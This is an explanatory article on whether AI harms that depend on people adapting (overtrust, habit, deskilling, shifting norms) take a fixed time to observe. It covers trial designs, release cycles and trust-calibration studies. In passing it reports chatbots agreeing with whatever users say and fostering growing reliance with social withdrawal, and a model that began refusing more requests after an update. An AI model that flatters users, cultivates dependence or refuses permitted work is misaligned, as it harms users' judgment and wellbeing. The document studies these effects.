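# Do some AI harms take a fixed time to observe? Trust, habits, skills and norms

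## Why might some AI harms take a fixed time to appear?

Artificial intelligence can harm people through a single bad output, such as a wrong dose of medicine, or by changing them. A user may come to trust a system too much, turn to it out of habit, lose a skill, or accept as normal something that once seemed wrong. These changes take time, so a company that releases a new AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or similar tool) every few months may replace a model before anyone knows how it affected its users. One argument is that faster development cannot shorten this wait, because people do not change faster when engineers work faster. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly people change and how early researchers can detect the change.

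In January, a hypothetical clinic adopts an AI assistant that reads each patient's notes and proposes a diagnosis, which the doctor may accept or reject. For the first few weeks the doctors check every proposal against their own reading of the notes, and the clinic makes fewer mistakes. By April they check less, because the assistant has nearly always been right. By July some of them no longer form their own view before seeing the assistant's, and one day when it is offline they miss a condition they would have caught the year before. Tests in January would have found nothing wrong with the assistant or the doctors, and the supplier had already replaced the January version in May, before the missed diagnosis.

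Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a user's trust in a tool and familiarity with it can change greatly between the first use and a later one, and that exposure can also alter how the user works without the tool. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

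### Release, observation and repair

The May replacement matters because AI companies rely partly on released models to learn what goes wrong. In *iterative deployment*, a company releases a system, observes what happens in use, fixes what it can in the successor to make it safer, and then releases that.

In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", with less powerful versions released first so that society would have more than one chance to get things right. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later explained this policy. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with outsized caution and initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, each of which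 can offer safety lessons for the next.

The same statement gives a second reason for gradual release, which is to allow society time to adapt. Adaptation in that statement is something to hope for, but in the argument about waiting times an *adaptation* is any lasting change, good or bad, in a person or group caused by using an AI system or living with it. OpenAI's list of possible harms includes "shifts in dominant values and societal norms", which are adaptations in this sense.

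Two durations determine whether the loop can catch a harmful adaptation in time. *Observation time* runs from a person's first use of a system until someone can detect a harm and attribute it to that system. *Exposure* is how long and how much the person uses the system. The *release interval* is the time between one model and its successor. When observation time exceeds the release interval, the successor goes into use before its makers can learn from the harm its predecessor caused.

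### Four kinds of adaptation

Trust is how much a person relies on a system's output without checking it. A habit is a pattern of use in which the person turns to the system without deciding to. A skill, here, is what a person can do unaided. Norms are a group's shared expectations about what is normal or acceptable, including when people should consult a machine. At the clinic, trust, habits and skills changed together, and norms will have changed too once the staff start to see a new colleague who insists on reading the notes first as slow.

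Researchers have several names for harms that develop this way. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call them "accumulative". Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, use "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or only appear, as the interaction continues. A third name is "interaction harms", because they arise between a person and a system over many exchanges that may each look harmless. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies emotional harms from chatbots, treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single conversation, partly because the person affected may be unable to perceive them.

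However, a change in a user is not in itself a harm. People ask for advice to change their minds, and Li and colleagues cite studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely shortly after use. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and connect it to the system. At the clinic, the harm is the missed diagnosis rather than the drop in checking, which might even be sensible if the assistant is reliable enough.

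### Faults that testing can find sooner

Suppose the clinic's assistant had instead confused two drugs with similar names. That fault would have been present from the start, and enough test cases would have exposed it before any doctor saw the product. With more computing power, developers can find faults of this sort sooner.

For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took about 1.3 million past conversations with an older model, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, deleted the model's reply in each, and had a candidate model write a new one. They then searched the new replies for undesired behaviour and estimated how often it would occur after release. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15, or a little under 7. Running more conversations widens coverage, but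 the researchers do not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Replay uses recorded user messages, and the candidate model writes one new reply in each conversation. The exchange ends there, so nobody has used the new model for weeks or months. A company can therefore learn a good deal about the model from replay, but very little about how using it will change people. One source of error OpenAI lists is that users may adapt to what a new model can do.

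In an afternoon, testers can measure a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, but not what a year of agreement does to a user's judgment. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimizing language models for users' well-being, similarly argues that one-shot preference tests give a strong signal about immediate perceived quality but a weak one about delayed consequences such as gradual over-reliance. Early testing can thus identify a likely cause of a slow harm without showing whether the harm follows or how large it is.

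### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some harms from AI exist only once people have adapted to it.
2. Adaptation needs exposure.
3. Human exposure runs in calendar time.
4. Faster AI research does not speed up that exposure.
5. Observation time for these harms therefore has a floor, which faster AI research does not lower.

The steps do not come from any one author, and they differ in how much support they have.

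Evidence for the first includes work on accumulative and longitudinal harm, along with some distressing case reports. *Position* draws on literature in which families describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot, with social withdrawal and loss of sleep, and rarely any single catastrophic reply. These accounts have no comparison group, so they cannot establish what caused the decline. But they make it plausible that some harms are not present in any form on the first day of use, when a tester might look for them. They also suggest that the minimum time for harm to appear may be weeks for some people, much shorter than the clinic's six months.

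The second step is close to true by definition, but norms can shift even among people who have never used the system. A patient at the clinic may come to expect that a computer has checked the notes, and may distrust a doctor who works without one. For norms, exposure therefore includes use of the system by the people around you.

The third step doesn't specify whether exposure means the amount of use or the time over which it happens. If only the amount mattered, researchers could pay volunteers to use a system ten hours a day and get their answer early. An example from Mitchell and colleagues suggests that elapsed time itself matters. Someone who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, but someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in growing danger. The amount of text is about the same, but the ten weeks change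 its meaning. During that time the person has also slept, worked, quarrelled and talked to other people, which an intensive session can't reproduce.

The fullest source for the fourth step is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay on what would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. It describes *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up while human thought, learning and interaction speed up much less, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. The effect is the same as slowing down everything that does not accelerate with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with every human awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They worry about hasty decisions and do not discuss studies of users, but their premise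 still applies to them, because a doctor's six months with an assistant is one of the processes that stay at human speed.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about laboratory science. He lists the "speed of the outside world" among the things that limit what even very intelligent machines could achieve. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time that may be irreducible, and he says the same of anything that involves communicating with people. O'Reilly attributes a broader view to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that human adoption sets the pace of technological change as a whole. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) likewise remarks that the way people live "has a lot of inertia even with much better tools", though it allows for a second scenario in which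 superintelligence spreads too fast for society to adapt in the normal way.

The fourth step is also the most open to objection, because faster research yields different products, which may change people at a different rate. Li and colleagues suggest that conversational AI could tighten the loop between observing and influencing a user, because it tailors replies to the person, infers meaning from what they say and, where memory is on, carries details from one session to the next. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no measured comparison with social media. If they are right, newer models might produce adaptations sooner than older ones did. Researchers could then observe them sooner, but only because the harm itself would occur sooner.

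### A weak version and a strong version

People often make two claims together. The *weak version* is that faster model development does not by itself shorten observation time. The *strong version* is that no method can shorten observation time for harms that depend on adaptation.

The numbered steps support only the weak version. The strong version also requires the premise that nothing can substitute for exposure. This is a much larger claim, because it rules out every present and future technique, including early measurements that reliably predict later outcomes. One technique that worked for one harm of this kind would refute the premise. The weak version would still hold, because the time saved would come from better study methods, not from releasing models faster.

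Amodei in effect accepts something like the weak version of the claim and rejects the strong one. He argues that intelligence may eventually find ways around limits that are hard in the short run. For example, a new experimental method might let scientists learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. Whether anything comparable exists for human trust or skill is an empirical question. The answer matters for release policy, because a company could save time by investing in measurement if the weak version is true, but could only wait or accept the risk if the strong version is true.

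### What the wait consists of

Observation time has four parts, and AI could speed up some much more than others. The table shows this for the earlier clinic example, using invented durations. The last column assumes that AI makes analysis and publication ten times faster.

| Part | What happens | Months at present | Months with the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Doctors work with the assistant until they have changed | 6 | 6 |
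| Data collection | Researchers test the doctors and gather enough cases | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis | Researchers compare them with doctors who had no assistant | 2 | 0.2 |
| Publication | Researchers write up the result, referees review it, and the supplier learns of it | 8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 18 | 9 |

If *E*, *C*, *A* and *P* are the four parts and *k* is the speed-up, the total is *E* + *C* + (*A* + *P*)/*k*. The total never falls below *E* + *C*, which is eight months here, however large *k* becomes. If the supplier releases a new version every four months, four successors appear before the eighteen-month result, and two would still appear if the wait were halved to nine months.

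Exposure is hard to shorten because it can't be divided among people. If a hundred doctors each use the assistant for two days, none of them has had the exposure that one doctor gets in two hundred days. A larger group does speed up data collection, since rare mistakes turn up sooner among more doctors, and some of the data can be collected during the exposure period.

Collecting the data is also difficult. Mitchell and colleagues survey controlled studies of chatbot users that ran for three to twelve weeks. Participants in these studies drop out, and those who know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently. AI could recruit participants, administer tests and read logs, but private companies hold most records of ordinary use and control access to them. Amodei objects generally to the idea that AI can only analyse data that humans have gathered, and expects it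 to design and run experiments and invent new ways of measuring. If he is right, *C* would shrink too, and *E* would be the minimum.

Analysis is the easiest part to speed up, up to a point. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may be driving the use, or both. Telling these apart takes repeated observations and a suitable comparison group, and more computing afterwards can't make up for failing to recruit one. AI can draft a paper in minutes, but referees and regulators still work at human speed, so the table's tenfold figure for publication is probably generous.

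The table also assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout. Wang and Baiocchi explicitly assume this for the trials they design, in which nobody retrains or updates the algorithm between the first decision and the last. But the clinic's supplier released a new version in May, so when the researchers begin testing in July, the doctors have spent four months with one version and two with another. To attribute the change in the doctors to the first version, the researchers would need a group of doctors who had kept it. Frequent releases can therefore make observation time longer, because they leave fewer people who have used only one model.

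## How can researchers tell that people have changed?

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong observes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Researchers measure accuracy, reliance and trust right after people use the tool, so they cannot tell whether any effect lasts. In a one-day trial at the clinic in January, every doctor would have been a first-time user, but by July the clinic had no first-time users left.

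To learn about July, researchers have to compare people who have different histories with the tool but are working at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects based on this kind of comparison.

### Four effects

Suppose a hospital group runs many clinics like this one. In January, researchers randomly assign its doctors to four groups, and in July they test every doctor. The accuracy figures are invented.

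| Past six months | Day of the test | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | No assistant | 80% |
| No assistant | Assistant | 88% |
| Assistant | Assistant | 84% |
| Assistant | No assistant | 74% |

Write *Y*(past, now) for a group's average accuracy, with 1 for the assistant and 0 for no assistant, so that *Y*(0,1) is the 88% scored by first-time users. In this shorthand, Wang and Baiocchi's effects are:

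- The *global effect*, *τ* = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0), is the difference between constant assistance and none at all. Here it is 84 − 80 = +4 percentage points.
- The *immediate effect*, *δ* = *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0), is what assistance does for someone who has never had it before: 88 − 80 = +8.
- The *habituation effect*, *Δ* = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1), is the difference in assisted performance between long-exposed and first-time users: 84 − 88 = −4.
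- The *skilling effect*, *λ* = *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0), is the difference in unassisted performance between people who have used the tool and people who never did: 74 − 80 = −6. A negative value means *deskilling*.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because *Y*(0,1) cancels when they are added:

*δ* + *Δ* = [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] = *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = *τ*

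In the example, the immediate effect of +8 and the habituation effect of −4 add up to a global effect of +4. On the first day of a trial nobody has a history with the tool, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate one. Researchers who stop after a day therefore find only the +8.

A manager who relied on that result would expect eight more correct diagnoses per hundred patients. After six months, the clinic makes four more when the assistant is working and six fewer when it is offline, compared with never having bought it. The purchase may still be a good one, because on these figures the clinic makes more correct diagnoses overall if the assistant is unavailable for less than 40% of cases.

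One-day trials can also make a tool look worse than it is. If people need practice before a tool helps them, the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, so a hospital might reject a tool that would have helped within a month. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest training sessions before real use.

They also warn that the signs do not show which behaviour caused them, so they recommend follow-up interviews. For example, doctors may lose accuracy over six months because they accept whatever the assistant proposes, or because they have grown tired of it and ignore it even when it is right. These two problems call for opposite remedies.

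### Why before-and-after tests mislead

Testing the same doctors in January and again in July would be simpler, but it would not isolate habituation, because the mix of patients changes with the season, doctors gain experience, and clinics lose staff. Suppose first-time users gained eight points from the assistant in January but would gain only five in July, because it handled the summer's cases less well. If the global effect fell from eight points to four, habituation would account for only one of the four lost points.

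In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using AI coding agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as one would expect if they had grown complacent. The same trend appeared in a comparison group of 228 developers on projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development rather than to the agents.

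Even so, the comparison can miss some effects of AI. If AI has changed how the whole profession reviews code, including on projects with no agents, subtracting one group's trend from the other's removes that effect too. Shifts in norms are especially easy to miss for this reason.

Measuring how far performance falls when the tool is taken away can also mislead. In the example, long-exposed doctors drop ten points when they lose the assistant, from 84% to 74%, but only six of those points come from a change in the doctors. The other four are the benefit the assistant was still providing. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that worse performance without a useful tool is not, by itself, evidence that using it damaged anyone. They suggest comparing each user with someone who spent the same period differently, since that person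 changes too.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want researchers to state how long after the last use they tested people, because a difference may fade, persist or grow. The −6 in the example applies to the first day without the assistant, so it doesn't show how soon the doctors would recover. Recovery time matters a good deal if outages last weeks but hardly at all if they last an hour.

### Staggered starts and stops

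Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial called a *stepped double wedge*, which keeps all four groups filled over time. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it. Others start at successive dates, and others begin with it and stop at successive dates. In Wang and Baiocchi's example, 20 people follow ten different schedules over five dates.

At each date, the people who have just started supply *Y*(0,1) and those who have just stopped supply *Y*(1,0). Everyone still waiting for the tool supplies *Y*(0,0), and everyone who has had it without a break supplies *Y*(1,1). Researchers can therefore estimate the four effects again at every date and find out whether the doctors' four-point loss had appeared by March or only in June, which is the design's main advantage for measuring observation time. Google used staggered starts in earlier experiments on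 how people learn to respond to online advertisements.

The design assumes that one doctor's use of the assistant does not affect how another doctor works, but colleagues talk and share norms. Where people influence each other, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole sites, so that everyone at a clinic follows the same schedule. Only 11 of the 274 trials they reviewed randomized groups this way.

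### Randomizing case by case

A cheaper method is to choose at random, for each patient, whether the doctor uses the assistant. Every doctor then handles some cases with the assistant and some without, and researchers compare the two sets. In the review, 52 trials randomized individual decisions this way.

A doctor who gets the algorithm's help on half of all cases has only half the exposure of one who always gets it, so shows only part of the adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for three patterns of behaviour. Under *automation bias*, people agree with the algorithm more often the more they have used it. Under *alert fatigue*, they heed it less after each wrong recommendation. Under gradual calibration, they learn to accept its good advice and reject the bad, moving towards *calibrated trust*, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is.

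The table applies their formulas to a long trial in which the algorithm is right 90% of the time and past exposure can change a person's chance of agreeing with it by up to 20 percentage points.

| Pattern | Change in accuracy with constant use | Change with use on half of cases | Estimate of the global effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | +16 | +8 | 8 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 points too high |
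| Gradual calibration | +20 | +10 | 10 points too low |

Automation bias improves accuracy in this model because people are no better at spotting the algorithm's errors than its successes. Agreeing more often with an algorithm that is right 90% of the time can therefore only help them. A doctor who used to catch the assistant's mistakes and gradually stopped looking would instead become less accurate. Randomizing case by case would then err in the opposite direction, overstating the assistant's benefit.

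The formulas also leave out deskilling, which would affect the cases handled without help. If half the exposure produces half the change in the July figures, doctors in a case-by-case trial would score 86% with the assistant and 77% without it. Researchers would report a gain of nine points, but doctors who always use the assistant would score only four points higher than doctors who never use it. Three of the five extra points arise because using the assistant has made the trial doctors worse at unaided work, which lowers the baseline. The other two arise because these doctors have lost only two points of assisted accuracy, while constant users lose four.

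Staggered trials avoid these errors, but they need more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, with exposure as influential as in the table, the staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 participants. When exposure mattered half as much, it needed about 830. The median trial in their review had 89. In a trial of that size, the case-by-case estimate may be closer to the truth despite its bias, but researchers can't easily use it to separate the other three effects.

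Few researchers have tried to separate them. Of the 274 trials in the review, 51 (18.6%) dealt with changing behaviour, even though all 274 included someone who used the algorithm more than once. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool did the searching and the first extraction of data. One author then checked its work and changed its answer on whether a trial dealt with changing behaviour 36 times.

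### When the system changes during the study

All of this assumes a fixed algorithm, but suppliers often update deployed models. A chatbot may also adapt to each user as it learns about them, while the user adapts to it. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models fall outside their framework for this reason and leave the problem to future work.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of such models. One described a model that began refusing more requests but kept the same name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Over three months of unnoticed updates, this expert said, "you're comparing apples and oranges". A study long enough to observe adaptation will very likely span an update, while a brief laboratory task rarely will.

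How much an update damages a study depends on whether all participants receive it at the same time. If they do, the comparison between groups stays fair, but the researchers are estimating the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version before others, a difference between the groups may be due to the versions rather than to changes in the people.

An update can also hide a change in users. Suppose the version released in May adds four points to everyone's accuracy with the assistant. Doctors who have had the assistant since January would then score 88% in July, the same as first-time users scored in January, so they would seem unchanged. But first-time users in July would score 92%. Researchers would discover the longer-term users' four-point loss only if they had kept some doctors from using the assistant until July.

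The obvious remedy is to hold the model constant, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Researchers can do this only if the supplier keeps the same version available, and experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want companies to guarantee that access for as long as a study runs.

Even then, the finding may concern a product that nobody uses any more. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which discusses trials in schools, describes how evidence can remain sound for the version studied while becoming less informative about the current one. But the paper does not treat every update as a new product, because models and interfaces may change quickly while functions such as diagnostic feedback stay much the same.

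The same reasoning applies at the clinic. If doctors stopped checking because the assistant was nearly always right, researchers can reasonably expect them to stop checking any successor that is also nearly always right. But if they stopped because a button made accepting a proposal easier than questioning it, the finding may not hold once the button is removed.

### When the comparison group disappears

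Each of the four effects contains either *Y*(0,0) or *Y*(0,1), and both are measured in people with no past exposure. Once every doctor has used the assistant for six months, researchers can still measure the 84% and the 74%, but the ten-point gap combines the effect of losing the tool with the effect of a change in the doctors. Waiting longer doesn't separate the two, and researchers may not get another chance to recruit unexposed people.

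METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a version of this problem when it studied experienced open-source software developers (METR, 2026). In its first study, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Its second study, which began in August 2025, produced data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI for it.

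This time more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The raw results suggested that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included no change. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those AI helps most.

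Developers' reluctance to work without AI was one cause, and METR thinks its pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed. It judges that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, so researchers still had a comparison group, though an unrepresentative one. METR expects the problem to worsen as models improve.

The study measured speed, but a study of deskilling would have to recruit the same reluctant people. Those who depend most on AI may be the most likely to refuse, so researchers could underestimate the harm. A staggered trial requires assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, which would stop developers from picking which tasks to submit. But METR expects that this would make the sample of developers even less representative, because some would have to give up AI for all their tasks.

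People can also agree to be in the control group and use AI anyway. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Of those given access, 42% used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group.

A gap of only seven percentage points in use makes the effect of AI hard to detect. Suppose that using AI lowered each user's unaided accuracy by six points, as at the clinic. The average difference between the two groups would be 7% of six, or about 0.4 points. To detect it as reliably as in a trial where one whole group used AI and the other didn't, researchers would need roughly 200 times as many participants. AI use can also change during a longer study. Among the quantitative social scientists whom Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding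 agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

Researchers have some ways to protect a comparison group. The experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues mentioned laptops that block AI sites, and an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to having used AI. One pointed out that companies often release products in stages, so academics could study the people who are still waiting. These staggered starts would provide a comparison group without asking anyone to give up a tool they already had, but only until the last group received it.

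METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These should improve compliance, but they leave participants less time to adapt. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used one of two AI models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Such a study is easier to staff because nobody has to work without AI, but that also means researchers can't estimate how either model affects people compared with having no AI.

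## How long does trust in an AI system take to settle?

People can change their minds about a system after one bad answer, or go on trusting it too much for years. Someone's trust may stop changing within days or weeks, but it can settle at a level that doesn't match how reliable the system is.

### How people learn what to trust

The usual starting point is *Trust in Automation* (2004) by John Lee and Katrina See. It treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) by Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues explains how trust changes with use. People compare what the system did with what they expected, then adjust their trust. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as accepting a wrong diagnosis without reading it, and too little leads to disuse, such as ignoring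 a correct one.

A simple formula with invented numbers shows how this learning might work. Let *T* be a doctor's estimate of how often the clinic's assistant is right. After each patient she moves a tenth of the way towards what she has just seen:

new *T* = *T* + 0.1 × (*x* − *T*)

Here *x* is 1 if the proposal seemed right and 0 if it seemed wrong. If her estimate starts at 50%, 22 good proposals in a row raise it to 95%, which happens on the second day if she sees 20 patients a day. If it is at 99%, one error lowers it to 89%, and another 22 good proposals bring it back to about 99%.

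She can only learn from the errors she notices. If she misses one, *x* is 1 and her trust goes up. As her trust grows, she checks less, so she misses more errors, and overtrust can sustain itself.

Later research has added to Lee and See's account. In an experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust*, people's trust in a model depended more on finding out whether its predictions had been right or wrong than on understanding how it reached them. A common hope had been that this understanding would lead people to trust a model appropriately. Participants instead based their trust on whether following the AI had recently helped or hurt them, much as in the formula. De Jong points out that errors are harder to notice with language models, because their fluency can make wrong answers look credible.

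### What happens in a single session

Trust can change quickly in experiments. De Jong describes experiments by Patricia Kahr and colleagues in which people made a series of legal decisions with AI advice. The participants' trust changed with the model's accuracy and the timing of its errors.

Trust can change quickly without becoming better calibrated. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to rate how far they trusted 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, in a session of about half an hour. Every participant saw some wrong assessments, including one that the AI had made confidently, but none saw the correct answers. The researchers had predicted that trust would become better calibrated over the 15 cases and found no evidence that it did. The formula would lead us to expect this, since people who cannot tell which answers are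 wrong cannot use the errors to adjust their trust.

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than their introduction to the system, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's performance. But performance differed from set to set, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had trusted the system equally. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about 5%.

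### Drivers over weeks

The best evidence on repeated use comes from cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over. Drivers show their trust by looking away from the road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran several such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of them. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. When the car did not detect hands on the wheel, it issued a reminder, then a series of stronger warnings, and finally locked the driver out of the system. Over about 12,000 miles with the automation on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

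*Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) reports that the rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder, which gave them time to do other things. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of an alert.

Drivers got feedback on the alerts every few miles, so a month was enough to learn their timing and how to satisfy the warning system. They got little information in that month about how dangerous it was to look away, because a lapse of attention rarely ends in a crash.

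In the other study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving without it. Two groups of ten did this more in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group, of nine, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning. An earlier study of ten Volvo drivers found a much steeper change. They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Ten drivers are too few for the exact ratio to be reliable, but the increase is consistent with the later results.

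A first-day test would have missed much of the change in how drivers behaved with automation. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 30 people new to automation, before and after six to eight weeks of using it on their commute. In the first test, drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with the automation on than without it. By the second, their attention with the automation on had fallen on easier roads. System warnings also became more frequent over the weeks.

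Some of the change had causes other than trust in the automation. The drivers in Strayer and colleagues' study also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks passed, but this happened whether or not the automation was on, so they may have grown comfortable with the car. Drivers' stated trust in the automation did not appear to influence how attentive they were. Researchers who rely on questionnaires could therefore conclude that trust has settled while drivers are still changing how they watch the road.

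### Months and years at work

Evidence on AI at work covers longer periods, but the studies are weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over six months. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Their average rating of AI's reliability, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.1 in the first survey to 5.0 in the second and was 4.9 in the third, so trust seems to have levelled off after two or three months.

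The respondents changed between surveys, however, as some people dropped out and others joined. There were 21 in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the second, so the rise in the reliability rating could reflect the change in who answered. The study also had no comparison group.

With that caution in mind, the third wave suggests that a trust rating can stay stable while people's ability to check answers changes. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. On the hardest of four test problems, fewer than half of the answers in the third wave were right, although most people who had used ChatGPT for it thought ChatGPT's answer was correct. Trust also differed by subject, as ratings of reliability rose while ratings of how safely AI handles data fell from 5.9 to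 4.9.

The longest exposure is in a field study of logistics. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts readily named the system's flaws but had still come to trust it. Their trust may have been well calibrated, since knowing where a tool fails can make it easier to rely on elsewhere. But the experts were looking back, and nobody had measured their trust when they started, so we can't tell from the interviews when it settled or how well it matched the system's performance.

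The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. Someone who counted only how often they accepted the system's plans would have mistaken this for distrust.

### Calendar time or errors?

None of these studies varied elapsed time and the number of errors separately. Researchers could do this by giving two groups the same 200 cases, containing the same ten errors, with one group working through them in a week and the other over three months. If both groups ended up equally well calibrated, that would indicate that calibration depends on the errors people encounter rather than on elapsed time.

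The evidence tends to support this. In the legal experiments, trust depended partly on when errors occurred, and outcomes seem to affect it more than explanations do. The Volvo drivers who were distracted from the start were recruited because they drove a lot on highways, where the automation works best. They may have gained in two weeks the experience that took others a month. But they also had newer software than the other groups, and the researchers could not say whether that explained the difference.

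If calibration depends on noticed errors, its speed depends on how many errors a person notices each week. That number is the cases they handle per week, multiplied by the system's error rate and the share of errors they notice. The table applies this calculation to a doctor who sees 100 patients a week and needs to notice five errors before she knows roughly when to check. The figure of five is an assumption for illustration.

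| Assistant is wrong in | Share of errors she notices | Noticed errors per week | Weeks to notice five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 10 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 1 case in 100 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 50% | 0.05 | 100 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 500 |

She learns how much to trust the least reliable assistant within a week, but needs about two years for the most reliable one, or nearly ten if she has largely stopped checking. A supplier that releases a new version every four months will have replaced the assistant long before then. Calibration takes longer with more reliable models because users see fewer errors to learn from.

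More reliable assistants also do less damage in the meantime. Over 50 working weeks, a doctor who notices half of the worst assistant's errors lets 250 through. With the best assistant, she lets only four or five through, even if she notices just one error in ten. Relying heavily on such an assistant may be reasonable. But if its few errors all concern one disease that she would have recognised herself, she would trust it far too much on patients with that disease, possibly for years, even though her estimate of its overall reliability would be almost exactly right.

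Calendar time matters too, because some errors take a while to discover. A driver sees at once that the car is drifting out of its lane, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out until the patient returns months later, and seeing more patients does not shorten that delay. If the patient goes to another hospital, the doctor may never find out.

### Showing people more errors

A trainer could give the doctor 50 old cases, including five that the assistant got wrong, and tell her the right answer after each one. In a day she would see as many errors as she would otherwise notice in two years.

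This would teach her which kinds of case to check, but could mislead her about how often to check. She would see the assistant fail in 10% of the training cases when it really fails in 0.1%, so she might start ignoring good advice. The trainer would also have to tell her the true rate, and she might still trust her own experience over that figure.

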